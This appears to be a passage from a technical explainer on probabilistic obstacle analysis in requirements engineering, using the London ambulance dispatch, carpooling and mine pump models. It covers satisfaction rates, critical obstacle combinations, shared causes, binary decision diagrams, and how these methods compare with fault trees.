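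For several other common refinements, the goal's rate is also the product of its subgoals' rates. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of software that must release a car's handbrake when the motor speeds up. The software can observe only a sensor reading, not the motor itself, so the goal splits into acting correctly on the reading and having a reading that matches the motor. Both must hold. He also describes a train that may enter the next stretch of track only on a "go" signal. This goal has three parts: the signal changes to "go", the train then enters the next stretch, and it stays where it is until it enters.

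### The ambulance calculation

The drive has a rate of 0.957. For the other leaf goals, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde give only the results: 0.98 for allocating an ambulance within a minute, 0.98 for mobilising one that is already on the road, 0.90 for the fax and 0.95 for the phone. They also assume that 60% of allocated ambulances are at their station. The calculation then goes up the goal model in four steps.

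1. Mobilisation at the station, where either message is enough: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.995.
2. Mobilisation in general, with two cases: 0.60 × 0.995 + 0.40 × 0.98 = 0.989.
3. Arrival within 13 minutes of allocation, a milestone refinement: 0.989 × 0.957 = 0.947, if the drive's rate is left unrounded.
4. Arrival within 14 minutes of the report, also a milestone refinement: 0.98 × 0.947 = 0.928.

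The service would therefore reach 92.8% of incidents in time, short of the required 95%.

In step 2, the 2012 and 2013 papers and van Lamsweerde's lecture slides from August 2012 all give 0.984 instead of 0.989. This must be a misprint, because 0.984 would have given a final rate of 92.3%, while the published results for steps 3 and 4 agree with 0.989. The error therefore did not affect the conclusion.

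The ten invented calls from the previous section are a small test of the milestone rule. Crews mobilised within two minutes on nine of the calls, and the drive took at most 11 minutes on eight. The rule's estimate is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but eight of the ten ambulances arrived in time. The difference comes mainly from call 8, where a short drive made up for a slow mobilisation. Under the milestone rule, a parent goal always fails when one step fails, so the rule will tend to underestimate how often the goal is met when steps have time limits. The general rule can include such recoveries, but it requires an estimate of how often a fast drive makes up for a slow mobilisation.

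The case rule produces an average, which fits the 2013 definition of a satisfaction rate as a share of behaviours. Cailliau's 2018 thesis keeps the rule but redefines the rate as the lowest probability in any state, which an average does not give. An ambulance is already either at its station or on the road when dispatchers allocate it, so these are different states. The lower of their two rates is 0.98, and using it instead of 0.989 would lower the top goal's rate to 91.9%. Engineers who want the worst case would need to use the lower rate at this step and leave out the 60%.

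### Violation severity and critical combinations

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde measure the shortfall by subtracting the computed rate from the required rate, and call the result the violation severity:

SV(G) = required satisfaction rate − computed satisfaction rate

The severity for the top goal is 0.95 − 0.9277 = 0.0223, or 2.23 percentage points. Out of 1,000 incidents, about 72 ambulances would be late, 22 more than the standard allows. A negative severity means the system exceeds its target.

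A combination of obstacles is critical for a goal if it makes the violation severity positive. Here, a combination is the set of obstacles that engineers include in the calculation, with the others set to zero. The obstacles in it do not have to affect the same ambulance. The drive has four leaf obstacles, but an unfamiliar area and a broken GPS matter only together, which leaves eight combinations to compare. In the table below, allocation and mobilisation keep their computed rates throughout.

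| Obstacles to the drive | Published rate of top goal | Recomputed rate | Recomputed severity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost, traffic jam, breakdown | 92.77% | 92.77% | 2.23 |
| Lost, traffic jam | 93.20% | 93.23% | 1.77 |
| Traffic jam, breakdown | 94.54% | 94.55% | 0.45 |
| Lost, breakdown | 94.61% | 94.62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic jam | 95.02% | 95.02% | −0.02 |
| Lost | 95.10% | 95.10% | −0.10 |
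| Breakdown | 96.44% | 96.44% | −1.44 |
| None | 96.92% | 96.92% | −1.92 |

The published rates for the three pairs are slightly too low. They exactly match the results of adding the obstacles' probabilities, a shortcut the paper itself warns against. The errors are at most 0.03 points and don't change which combinations are critical.

The table shows that any two of the three obstacles together bring the service below 95%, though no single one does. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde conclude that engineers should first deal with getting lost and traffic jams, the most severe pair. Eliminating only one obstacle would leave a pair that still keeps the service below 95%, so engineers would have to eliminate two or find an improvement elsewhere.

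A very small change in probability can determine whether an obstacle is labelled critical or harmless here. Traffic jams alone leave the service at 95.02%. If 2.1% of ambulances got stuck instead of 2%, the rate would be 94.93% and traffic jams alone would be critical. Few services could measure traffic jams precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so the severities in the table are more informative than the labels.

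### All obstacles together or one at a time

The 92.8% comes from what Cailliau and van Lamsweerde call global impact analysis, which includes all the obstacles at once and shows whether the design as a whole meets its target. To find where the losses come from, they add a local impact analysis, in which they keep one leaf goal at its computed rate and set all the others to 1.

In the ambulance model, no single leaf goal brings the top goal below the 95% standard, but the five together do. With everything else perfect, the drive would leave the top goal at 95.7%, allocation at 98%, and mobilisation on the road at 99.2%. The fax has the lowest rate of any leaf goal, 0.90, but its local impact is zero because the calculation assumes the phone always works. The phone's local impact is also zero, because its calculation assumes the fax always works.

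Local analysis therefore cannot show that a design is safe, and it can completely miss the failure of a backup. Its advantage is that it needs only one calculation per leaf goal. Cailliau's thesis applies the same idea to single leaf obstacles, setting the probabilities of all the others to zero. This test is stricter because whether an obstacle is critical depends on what else is going wrong. None of the combinations in the table would be critical under it, because a service with perfect allocation and mobilisation could have all three problems on the road and still reach 95.7% of incidents in time.

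Planners can also use the full model to estimate how much removing one problem would raise the top goal. Eliminating traffic jams would raise it by 1.85 points, from 92.77% to 94.62%. Perfect allocation would raise it slightly more, to 94.66%. Allocation does not appear in the table of combinations because the published obstacle tree covers only the drive, so a planner who looked only at that table could overlook the most valuable single improvement.

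### The cost of trying every combination

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde find the critical combinations of leaf obstacles by generating every possible combination, computing the severity of each and sorting the results. If several high-level goals matter, they weight the severities by the goals' priorities, which again requires choosing weights.

Each additional leaf obstacle doubles the number of combinations. A model with 14 leaf obstacles has 16,384 combinations, and one with 63, as in their later carpooling study, has more than nine quintillion. A computer checking a million combinations per second would need nearly 300,000 years to check them all. For larger systems, they suggest algorithms that find a Pareto front, which here means the most severe combination of each size. They had not yet implemented these algorithms in 2013.

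In his thesis, Cailliau examines combinations of obstacles in order of size. Engineers first resolve the obstacles that are critical alone, then look for critical pairs, and so on. In his example, a system that supplies water to a pool of spent nuclear fuel, three obstacles are critical alone. Of the 91 possible pairs, 39 are critical, but 36 of these contain at least one of those three obstacles, which leaves three new pairs to consider. Adding an obstacle can never raise the computed rate, so any combination that contains a smaller critical one is also critical, and engineers can skip it.

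Searching obstacle combinations by size works well when a few obstacles cause most of the trouble, which Cailliau reports has been his experience. It works badly when many obstacles each do a little damage. Suppose eleven independent obstacles each defeat a goal in 0.5% of cases, and the target is 95%. With any ten of them, the goal is still satisfied in 95.1% of cases, but with all eleven the rate falls to 94.6%. An engineer would find no critical combination until reaching the full set of eleven. The global analysis would have shown the violation at once, and the sensible response would be to fix whichever obstacle is cheapest to fix.

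Cailliau also plots each combination's severity against its probability, so that engineers can concentrate on those that are both severe and likely. The plot is helpful for single obstacles but can mislead for pairs, because he multiplies the two obstacles' probabilities, which gives the chance that both occur together. An ambulance gets lost and also gets stuck in traffic in only about four cases in 10,000, yet these two obstacles lower the estimate for the top goal by 3.7 points, almost entirely through ambulances that have just one of the problems. Engineers could therefore dismiss this pair as unlikely, even though it is the most severe pair in the model.

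### How does this differ from a fault tree?

Safety engineers have long used fault trees for a similar purpose. A fault tree traces an unwanted event, such as a pump failing to start, down through AND and OR gates to basic events with known probabilities. An obstacle tree has the same shape and, for independent events, uses the same arithmetic. A fault tree can also include the conditional factors, because an analyst could add "the crew does not find its way" as one more basic event with a probability of 0.95.

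Fault trees and obstacle analysis both propagate probabilities using the ordinary rules for independent events, so Cailliau and van Lamsweerde were too harsh in 2012 when they wrote that fault trees use "ad hoc rules". In the 2013 version, they wrote more mildly that the rules "may appear ad hoc" because the nodes of a fault tree are only event names and its links have no precise meaning. In a goal model, by contrast, engineers can define each obstacle in temporal logic and check whether the smaller obstacles imply the larger one.

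The probabilistic method has only part of that advantage. Logic can confirm a link only if the smaller obstacle always leads to the larger one. In the ambulance's obstacle tree, breakdowns meet this condition, but the links for getting lost and for traffic jams depend on the estimates of 95%, 99% and 98%, which can't be derived by proof.

A fault-tree analyst has to think of the unwanted event at the top of the tree. In obstacle analysis, engineers derive one from every leaf goal, so they are less likely to miss an entire kind of failure, provided that the goal model is complete. They can then trace the consequences up to a goal that has a required rate. Cailliau compares the combinations of leaf obstacles that defeat a goal with the cut sets of a fault tree, the combinations of basic events sufficient to cause the top event. He points out that a fault tree stops at its top event, whereas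 his calculation continues through the goal model.

A cut set also differs from a critical combination. A single breakdown is enough to make one ambulance late, so it would be a cut set by itself in a fault tree for late arrivals. But breakdowns alone leave the service at 96.4%, which still meets the standard, so they are not a critical combination.

A fault tree could also produce the ambulance result. An analyst could choose "the ambulance arrives more than 14 minutes after the report" as the top event, place failures of allocation, mobilisation and driving beneath it, and calculate a probability of about 7.2%. This is equivalent to a satisfaction rate of 92.8%, and the analyst could compare it with the 5% that the standard allows. The goal model adds mostly to the work before and after the calculation. Beforehand, it gives engineers a systematic way to find the failures. Afterwards, they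 can add a countermeasure to the model as a new goal and calculate the rates again. Cailliau notes that fault-tree analysis has no mechanism of its own for resolving risks.

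## What happens when obstacles share a cause?

To reach the 92.8% estimate for the ambulance service, engineers multiply the success rates of successive steps, and they multiply the failure rates of the fax and the phone. Both calculations assume the goals are independent, meaning that success or failure at one doesn't change the chance of success at the other. A power cut, a flood or a wrong address breaks this assumption if it makes several goals fail at once. Assuming independence in such cases can make a design look worse or better than it is, depending on the structure of the model.

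### A proof of independence that fails

In 2013, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde stated as a proposition that the subgoals of any complete, consistent and minimal refinement are independent. They used this proposition to justify multiplying probabilities in their milestone rule and several other rules.

Their proof works by contradiction. It starts from two dependent subgoals, and by the paper's definition this means that the behaviours that meet one of them all meet the other, or all violate it. Each possibility conflicts with one of the properties of the refinement:

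1. If every behaviour that meets the first subgoal also meets the second, the second is superfluous and the refinement isn't minimal.
2. If every behaviour that meets the first subgoal violates the second, no behaviour can meet both and the refinement isn't consistent.

The argument establishes that neither subgoal guarantees or excludes the other. Multiplication requires a much stronger condition, which Cailliau and van Lamsweerde write down just after their definition as if it meant the same thing:

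P(G₁ | G₂) = P(G₁ | not G₂) = P(G₁)

Suppose a service meets both subgoals in 85 of 100 incidents, only the first in five, only the second in five, and neither in five. Neither subgoal guarantees or excludes the other, so the refinement can be minimal and consistent. But the service meets the second subgoal in 85 of the 90 incidents where it meets the first, and in only five of the other ten. It meets each subgoal in 90% of incidents, so multiplying the two rates gives 81% for meeting both, which is lower than the actual 85%.

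Cailliau gives his own counterexample in his 2018 thesis. To supply water to a pool of spent nuclear fuel, the system must open a valve and run a pump motor. Either subgoal can succeed without the other, but both need electricity. An open valve is therefore evidence that the power is on, which makes it more likely that the motor is running. The thesis omits the 2013 proposition, and Cailliau says independence is difficult to guarantee. He keeps the multiplication rules but warns that they can give wrong results when several goals share an obstacle.

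He also works out the size of the error. Suppose the power is off in 4% of cases and nothing else can go wrong. The valve and the motor then each have a rate of 0.96, and multiplying these gives about 0.92, which counts each power cut twice. The correct rate is 0.96, because out of 1,000 requests for water, both devices fail together in 40 and both work in the other 960.

### Is the estimate too low or too high?

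The parent goal needs both the pump and the valve, so it fails once when they fail on the same occasion and twice when they fail on separate occasions. A shared cause makes them fail together more often, so multiplying their probabilities underestimates how often the goal is satisfied.

With a backup it is the other way round. The ambulance model has a fax that fails in 10% of cases and a phone that fails in 5%, and multiplication predicts that both will fail in only 0.5%. Suppose that both use the same telephone line, which is down in 4% of cases, and that their total failure rates are still 10% and 5%. When the line is working, the fax then fails in 6.25% of cases and the phone in about 1.04%. The chance that both fail is

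0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 × 0.0104 = 0.0406

This is eight times the original figure. The rate for mobilising an ambulance at its station drops from 0.995 to 0.959, and the rate for the top goal drops from 92.8% to 90.8%. The shortfall against the 95% standard almost doubles, from 2.2 to 4.2 percentage points, although no leaf goal has become less reliable.

The 2013 proposition applies only to minimal refinements, and the refinement into fax and phone isn't minimal. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde multiplied the two rates, but even a valid proof of the proposition would not have covered this case.

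A shared cause doesn't affect a refinement into cases. Fog might slow down mobilisation both at the station and on the road, but the two subgoals can't fail for the same ambulance, so the weighted average remains correct.

Engineers who know only the separate rates can still calculate how wrong the assumption could be. For the valve and the motor, the parent goal's rate must lie between 92% (if their failures never coincide) and 96% (if they always do). The product of their separate rates is close to the bottom of this range. For the fax and the phone, both could fail together in 0% to 5% of cases. This puts the top goal's rate between 90.2% and 93.1%, and the published 92.8% is near the upper end of that range.

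So when failures are rare, assuming independence gives nearly the lowest possible chance of success for steps that are all necessary, and nearly the highest for a step with a backup. Wrongly assuming independence is more dangerous for the backup, because engineers may trust it and then have it fail when they need it. For necessary steps, the estimate may be too low and lead engineers to pay for a countermeasure they don't need.

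### A pump and an alarm with one sensor

In 2004, Letier and van Lamsweerde found an example in their own design for a mine's pump control system. A sensor detected high water so that the software would start the pump. If the pump failed and the water kept rising, an alarm was supposed to get the miners out. But the alarm used the same sensor, so a sensor fault could leave the pump off and the alarm silent. They describe this as disastrous for the goal of keeping miners out of a flooded mine.

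They don't give figures for this effect, but invented ones show how large it could be. Suppose the pump fails to start in 1% of floods, the alarm fails in 1%, and the sensor causes half of the failures of each. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a one in 10,000 chance that both fail in a flood. The actual chance would be about one in 200, because the sensor alone makes both fail that often.

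Letier and van Lamsweerde discovered the problem while preparing a calculation. Their method relates measurable quantities by equations and assumes that the lowest-level quantities are independent. Higher-level quantities are independent if they share no lower-level quantity. Otherwise, engineers replace them with the equations that define them until all the remaining quantities are independent. If engineers doubt that the lowest-level quantities are independent, they must break these down further. The pump and the alarm turned out to share a sensor. This was a fault in the design as well as in the calculation, because a second sensor might have protected the miners, while a more accurate estimate would not have.

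### The carpooling study

Shared obstacles also affected the main test of the 2013 method, in which Cailliau and van Lamsweerde analysed a carpooling system that matches drivers with empty seats to passengers going the same way. The system's top goal is to get the passenger to the destination in at least 95% of ride requests. The model has 39 goals and 98 obstacles, 63 of which are leaf obstacles. The probabilities of the leaf obstacles came from the carpooling experience of the researchers and their colleagues.

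The full calculation gave the system a 66% chance of planning a requested ride and a 42.5% chance of completing a planned one. Multiplying the two gives a 28% chance of completing a requested ride, far below the required 95%. A low figure was to be expected because the model contained no countermeasures yet.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde then considered each leaf obstacle alone to find out which mattered most. Six of them were each enough to bring the top goal below 95%. The table lists their published violation severities. The fourth column gives the number of leaf goals that each obstacle seems to block, and the last gives the severity if the obstacle happens at most once per ride.

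| Obstacle | Probability | Published severity (points) | Leaf goals blocked (k) | Severity if counted once (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver gets lost | 6% | 6.6 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Traffic jam | 10% | 5.0 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Ride request cancelled | 3% | 3.7 | 3 | −2.0 |
| Wrong contact information | 7% | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Passenger late at pickup point | 6% | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Departure point confused | 3% | 0.9 | 2 | −2.0 |

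If an obstacle with probability p blocks k necessary leaf goals, multiplying the rates of those goals gives the top goal a rate of (1 − p)ᵏ. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde name the blocked leaf goals only for the lost driver, who may fail to reach the pickup point or the drop-off point. With p = 0.06 and k = 2, the top goal's rate is 0.94² = 0.884, 6.6 percentage points below the target. The table's values of k for the other five obstacles are inferred, but they reproduce every published severity to the decimal.

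The two researchers concluded that an unlikely obstacle can matter more than a likely one that blocks fewer goals. This would explain why lost drivers rank above traffic jams. Whether the conclusion is right depends on what an obstacle's probability refers to.

### One event or several?

Counting a lost driver twice makes sense because the driver makes two trips, one to fetch the passenger and one to the destination. If the chance of getting lost is 6% on each trip, and getting lost on one doesn't change the chance of getting lost on the other, then the correct rate is 0.94². But if 6% is the chance of getting lost at some point during the whole ride, the correct rate is 0.94, which is only one percentage point below the target.

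Counting a cancelled request three times is harder to defend. A passenger who cancels a request does so once, even if the cancellation makes three goals in the model fail. The three goals are unlikely to stand for three separate occasions, because the model has other leaf obstacles for cancellations at later stages. If there is only one occasion, 97% of requests are not cancelled at that stage and the obstacle is not critical. The same is probably true of a confused departure point, since a passenger normally enters the departure point once.

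These corrections change the order in which a team would tackle the obstacles. If the lost driver still counts twice and the others count once, cancelled requests, which had ranked third, become harmless. If the lost driver also counts once, traffic jams rank first by a wide margin. A team that could afford only one countermeasure might then spend its money on avoiding traffic instead of on better navigation.

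The critical pairs are even more sensitive. Of the 1,953 possible pairs of leaf obstacles, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde report that 470 are critical and that 63 of these contain none of the six obstacles in the table. These numbers can't both be right, because only 357 pairs contain at least one of the six. Adding the other 63 gives at most 420 critical pairs, so 470 is probably a misprint.

The three worst of the 63 pairs each combine two of these obstacles: a confused departure time, a confused arrival time and instructions that arrive too late. Each obstacle has a probability of 2%. The published severity of 2.8 points for each pair is consistent with each obstacle blocking two goals, since 0.98⁴ is 0.922. If each obstacle happened only once, a pair would leave the system at 96%, above its target. If every obstacle in the model happened at most once per ride, four would be critical alone,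 and only three other pairs would be critical instead of 63.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also report that they found no further critical triples. This can be true only if they left out every obstacle that belongs to a critical pair. For example, failed communication (3%), a driver who forgets (2%) and a driver who is late at the pickup point (2%) seem to block one goal each. Any two of them leave the system just above 95%, but all three together lower it to 93.2%.

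Double counting doesn't change the study's main conclusion. If each of the 63 leaf obstacles counted once and could defeat the top goal alone, the system would serve about 39% of requests instead of 28%, which is still much less than 95%. This conclusion is therefore more trustworthy than the ranking, although the researchers wanted to use the ranking to choose countermeasures.

The same question arises for delays in Letier and van Lamsweerde's response-time model. If a mobilised ambulance fails to arrive, the dispatchers send another. The model calculates the total response time by doubling the time of one ambulance and adding the time needed to notice the failure. This assumes that the second ambulance takes exactly as long as the first, which gives the right average but may make the spread too wide. If one ambulance's time has a standard deviation of three minutes, doubling that time gives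 a standard deviation of six minutes, while adding the times of two independent ambulances gives about 4.2. The true figure is probably in between, since both ambulances drive to the same place in similar traffic.

### Counting each obstacle once

In 2015, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering*, introduced a calculation that counts a shared obstacle only once. Instead of working out a rate for every goal on the way up, it first collects the ways in which the top goal can fail and assigns probabilities afterwards. It has four steps:

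1. Collect the goal's obstruction sets. An obstruction set is a minimal set of leaf obstacles and domain hypotheses that together make the goal fail. A leaf obstacle starts as a set of its own. If a larger obstacle needs two smaller ones, join each set for one with each set for the other. If either is enough, keep the sets separate and put them in one list. A leaf goal takes the list of its root obstacle, and a parent goal takes the lists of all its subgoals.
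2. Turn the list into one Boolean formula, with "and" between the members of a set and "or" between the sets.
3. Convert the formula into a binary decision diagram. This is a chart of yes/no questions, one for each obstacle or hypothesis, in a fixed order. Every path through the chart ends at 1 if the goal fails or at 0 if it doesn't.
4. Work backwards from the ends. The value of each question is p × (value after "yes") + (1 − p) × (value after "no"), where p is the probability of "yes". The value of the first question is the probability that the goal fails.

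The valve and pump motor subgoals have the same obstruction set, "no power". The formula "no power or no power" means the same as "no power", so the diagram contains only one obstacle. This correctly gives a failure probability of 0.04 and a rate of 0.96 for the goal. The diagram also removes such repetition in more complicated models, because each obstacle appears at most once on any path.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde illustrate the method with a fire alarm that has to notice a fire in time from its heat. The goal has three obstruction sets:

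- the fire is too far from the detector (0.004);
- the heat detector is broken (0.005), and a broken detector doesn't detect the fire (0.98);
- the detector notices the heat too late (0.009).

The figure of 0.98 belongs to a domain hypothesis and allows for the few broken detectors that still work well enough. Their diagram asks first whether the detector is broken. If it is, the next question is whether this prevents detection. If the detector is intact or still works, the remaining questions are about distance and then delay. The calculation starts with the last question:

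- Too late: 0.009
- Too far away: 0.004 × 1 + 0.996 × 0.009 = 0.0130
- Broken detector prevents detection: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.0130 = 0.9803
- Detector broken: 0.005 × 0.9803 + 0.995 × 0.0130 = 0.0178

The alarm therefore detects the fire in time in 98.2% of cases. The older rules give the same result, because no obstacle appears in more than one of the three sets: 0.996 × (1 − 0.005 × 0.98) × 0.991 = 0.982. The example explains the new procedure well, but the procedure is necessary only when a model has a shared obstacle, such as the power cut.

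The diagram also lets engineers quickly repeat a calculation with different probabilities. Cailliau tested both methods on a randomly generated model with 10,000 goals and 10,000 obstacles. The older method took about 13 seconds and the new one about 18. But once the obstruction sets and the diagram existed, recalculating the result took five milliseconds.

### Where the new method needs care

Cailliau considers the diagrams more general than the older rules because they don't depend on the type of refinement. However, the first step gives a parent goal the obstruction sets of all its subgoals, which is correct only if the parent needs every subgoal. This step is wrong for the fax and the phone, because a broken fax alone doesn't stop the crew from getting the message. Cailliau acknowledges a similar problem with refinements into cases, where his older rule gives a higher and more precise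 rate. Applying the new rule literally to the whole ambulance model, with the original failure rates, would give the top goal a rate of about 78.6% instead of 92.8%.

The diagram itself can handle a backup if engineers collect the sets differently. They need to join each set for the fax with each set for the phone, as they would for an obstacle that needs two smaller ones. With the shared telephone line, and after removing sets that contain a smaller one, this leaves two:

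- the line is down;
- the fax is broken and the phone is broken.

The diagram then gives a failure probability of 0.0406, the same as the direct calculation.

Counting every obstacle once can also be a mistake. In the carpooling model, "driver gets lost" would count as one event in the diagram even if the driver could get lost on both trips. Engineers would have to create a separate leaf obstacle for each trip, but would keep a single one for a cancelled request. The method can recognise that two parts of a model contain the same obstacle, but people still have to decide whether it is the same event.

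### Correlated leaf obstacles

Even with a correct diagram, the calculation assumes that leaf obstacles are independent, because it multiplies their probabilities along each path. In 2015, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde called obstruction sets "independent" if they had no element in common. But two obstacles with different names can have the same cause. In his thesis, Cailliau calls such sets "disjoint" instead and leaves experts to check whether the obstacles themselves are independent.

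The pump's power supply shows why analysts should check for shared causes. The pump has a backup diesel generator, so the supply fails only if the mains is down (5% of cases) and the generator also fails (1%). If these obstacles are independent, they coincide in 0.05% of cases. If a flood knocks out both in 0.5% of cases, and their total failure rates stay the same, the supply fails in about 0.52% of cases, about ten times as often.

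In Cailliau's full example, this would lower the pump motor's rate only from 81.7% to 81.3%. The pump's 14% chance of mechanical failure matters much more than the flood. But if engineers fixed that problem, a tenfold error in the power supply could determine whether the system met a strict target.

If engineers know about the flood, they can add it to the model as a leaf obstacle that affects both the mains and the generator. They also have to lower the other failure rates so that the totals stay at 5% and 1%. The diagram will then count the flood once. This works well for a distinct, known event, but less well for a cause such as heavy workload, which can make many kinds of mistake slightly more likely without definitely causing any of them.

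Another option is to leave the cause out and estimate the overlap directly. In 2013, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde suggested replacing two dependent obstacles with three: only the first occurs, only the second occurs, or both occur. These three are mutually exclusive, so engineers should add their probabilities instead of combining them with the rule for independent obstacles. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde had called them independent, an error Cailliau corrected in his thesis. Engineers also need to know how often both original obstacles occur together, and they can't calculate this from the separate failure rates.

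## How can a goal be graded by a measured quantity?

In the obstacle calculations, an ambulance either meets or misses each leaf goal, however late it is. Letier and van Lamsweerde had published a method that uses the number of minutes in 2004, eight years before the first paper on obstacle probabilities. In that method, engineers add up the minutes through the goal model and compare only the total at the top with the deadline.

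### Quality variables and objective functions

Engineers first give the goal one or more quality variables. For the top ambulance goal, the quality variable is the response time, the time from the first report of an incident to the arrival of the first ambulance. Its definition includes a sample space, the set of cases in which engineers measure it. Only reported incidents count here, as in the satisfaction rate.

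An objective function then turns the values from many cases into one number to maximise or minimise. Letier and van Lamsweerde give the ambulance goal two of these:

| Objective function | Definition | Target | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-minute response rate | P(response time ≤ 8 min) | 50% | 35% |
| 14-minute response rate | P(response time ≤ 14 min) | 95% | 80% |

The British government had set both targets by 1992. The 14-minute rate is the satisfaction rate of the 14-minute goal, and the 8-minute rate can be calculated from the same measurements without adding a second goal. Engineers could also minimise the average response time. In the ten invented calls used earlier, the 8-minute rate is 30%, the 14-minute rate is 80% and the average is 13.1 minutes. If the slowest ambulance had taken 100 minutes instead of 40, both rates would be unchanged, but the average would rise to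 19.1 minutes. The quality variable therefore measures how late an ambulance was, but an objective function calculated from it may not reflect this.

Engineers find quality variables by searching the wording of a goal for the conditions it constrains. In the 2004 version of the model, the mobilisation goal requires the service to mobilise an ambulance to the incident's location within three minutes, and the ambulance must be less than 11 minutes away. This gives four variables: whether the service ever mobilises an ambulance, how long this takes, whether the ambulance goes to the wrong place, and how many minutes' drive away it is.

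Two variables of the same goal can have different sample spaces. For example, an alarm in a mine should sound if and only if the water is above a critical level. Letier and van Lamsweerde measure missed alarms over the moments when the water becomes critical, with a target of at most one in 10,000. They measure false alarms per eight-hour shift, with a target of one in 1,000, because a false alarm can lose the mine a shift of work. A single error rate for the alarm would mix a danger to miners with a loss of production.

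### How does a quality variable differ from an obstacle?

An obstacle is a way for a goal to fail, and a quality variable measures how well the system meets the goal. For example, a traffic jam is an obstacle to the drive, and the number of minutes lost on the road is a quality variable. Identifying the obstacle shows engineers what to fix. They can't tell from a four-minute loss whether the crew was stuck in traffic or took a wrong turn, but they can tell how much time the rest of the service would have to make up.

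Quality variables and obstacles overlap when the variable can only be true or false. "The ambulance goes to the wrong place" is a quality variable in the 2004 model but could also be an obstacle in an obstacle tree. Letier and van Lamsweerde note that engineers can also define quality variables for obstacles, but they omit the details for lack of space.

### Equations instead of combination rules

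A refinement equation links the quality variables of a parent goal to those of its subgoals. The top ambulance goal has two:

response time = mobilisation time + expected driving time + delay on the road

incident dropped = no ambulance mobilised, or wrong destination, or mobilised ambulance never arrives

The first equation adds minutes, and the second combines true/false values, as a fault tree does. Engineers attach the equations to a refinement rather than to the goal because each alternative design may need different ones. A countermeasure also changes the equations. For example, when dispatchers can send a replacement, an ambulance that never arrives adds a recovery delay to the response time, and the service drops the incident only if the recovery fails too.

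Some relationships are more complicated than a sum. For the distance to the nearest ambulance that the dispatchers know to be free, Letier and van Lamsweerde assume a square town and use

P(distance ≤ x) = 1 − (1 − x²/L²)ⁿ

L is the size of the town in minutes of driving, and n is the number of free ambulances multiplied by the share that the dispatchers' records correctly show as free. The expression in brackets is the chance that one ambulance is more than x minutes away, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all of them are. For example, if L is 20 minutes, ten ambulances are free and the records correctly show 98% of them as free, the chance of finding one within four minutes is 33%. If the records show half of them as busy, the chance drops to 18%. This effect of record errors on driving time would be hard to express with a pass/fail obstacle.

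Once the equations exist, engineers estimate a probability distribution for each variable at the bottom of the model, which says how likely each value is. For instance, call taking might last 60 seconds on average, with many short calls and a few long ones. To get the distribution of a sum of two independent times, they consider every way of splitting each total between the two and add up the probabilities:

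p₀(x) = ∫₀ˣ p₁(i) × p₂(x − i) di

The functions p₁ and p₂ are the probability densities of the two times, and p₀ is the density of their sum.

### Saving time on one leg and losing it on the other

Suppose mobilisation takes three minutes on average with a standard deviation of one minute, and the drive takes eight minutes with a standard deviation of two. If both times are independent and follow a normal distribution, the total is also normal, with a mean of 11 minutes and a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 minutes. The deadline of 14 minutes is 1.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the ambulance arrives in time in about 91% of cases.

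An engineer using pass/fail subgoals would split the 14 minutes into three for mobilisation and 11 for the drive. The crew meets the first limit in 50% of cases and the second in 93.3%. Multiplying these gives only 47%. The following table shows where the other cases went:

| Mobilisation within 3 min | Drive within 11 min | Share of incidents | Share of these reached within 14 min |
|---|---|---|---|
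| yes | yes | 46.7% | 100% |
| no | yes | 46.7% | 91.5% |
| yes | no | 3.3% | 49.5% |
| no | no | 3.3% | 0% |

The milestone rule counts only the first row. Most cases in the second row are recoveries like call 8 of the ten invented calls. The general rule for obstacles would also give 91% if engineers put 0.915 and 0.495 into it, but they would need the two distributions to calculate these numbers.

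The three-minute limit is rather strict here, since it equals the average. But even the best split, about 4.35 minutes for mobilisation and 9.65 for the drive, gives only 72%. Any fixed split has this problem, because a crew can't use time saved by another part of the service. The calculation with minutes also has a weakness, because bad weather might slow both legs on the same night. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two times, the rate falls from 91% to 87%.

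Engineers can also use the equations from the top down to find what a leaf goal must achieve. To reach 95% in this example, the average total must fall from 11 minutes to 10.3. If the drive can't get faster, mobilisation must take 2.3 minutes on average. Letier and van Lamsweerde call such a target a quantitative requirement when the new software is responsible for meeting it.

### Three dispatch systems

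Letier and van Lamsweerde used their equations to compare London's old paper-based system with two automated ones. System S1 automates call taking and the choice of an ambulance. System S2 also sends the mobilisation orders automatically. This is faster, but dispatchers lose radio contact with the crews and so take longer to notice a failed mobilisation.

| | Paper | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean call-taking time | 60 s | 50 s | 50 s |
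| Mean allocation time | 60 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Mean extra driving time from a poor choice of ambulance | 90 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Mean mobilisation time | 80 s | 80 s | 50 s |
| Mean time to detect a failed mobilisation | 2 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| **Reached within 8 minutes** | 30% | 47% | 52% |
| **Reached within 14 minutes** | 84% | 93% | 95% |

All three systems have 300 ambulances. Only S2 meets both government targets, and it meets the second exactly. Automation affects the 8-minute rate more than the 14-minute rate. S1 saves an average of 100 seconds over the paper system, which raises the 8-minute rate by 17 percentage points and the 14-minute rate by nine.

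The inputs are "plausible (but fictitious)", so these rates are not findings about London. Letier and van Lamsweerde write that they care more about the relative strengths of the alternatives than about exact values. This is a reasonable defence if an error, such as underestimating traffic, affects all the designs alike. It is weaker if the error affects only one design, as their second calculation shows. They had assumed that dispatchers wrongly believe an ambulance is free in 1% of cases and busy in 2%, and that 1% of mobilisations fail. When they raised these figures for S2 to 5%, 10% and 10%, its 8-minute rate dropped to 45% and its 14-minute rate to 90%.

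S2 is then worse than S1 on both measures if S1 keeps its original failure probabilities. This could easily happen, because S2 removes the radio contact that lets dispatchers correct their records. In 1992, crews caused this kind of error in the records by pressing status buttons in the wrong order.

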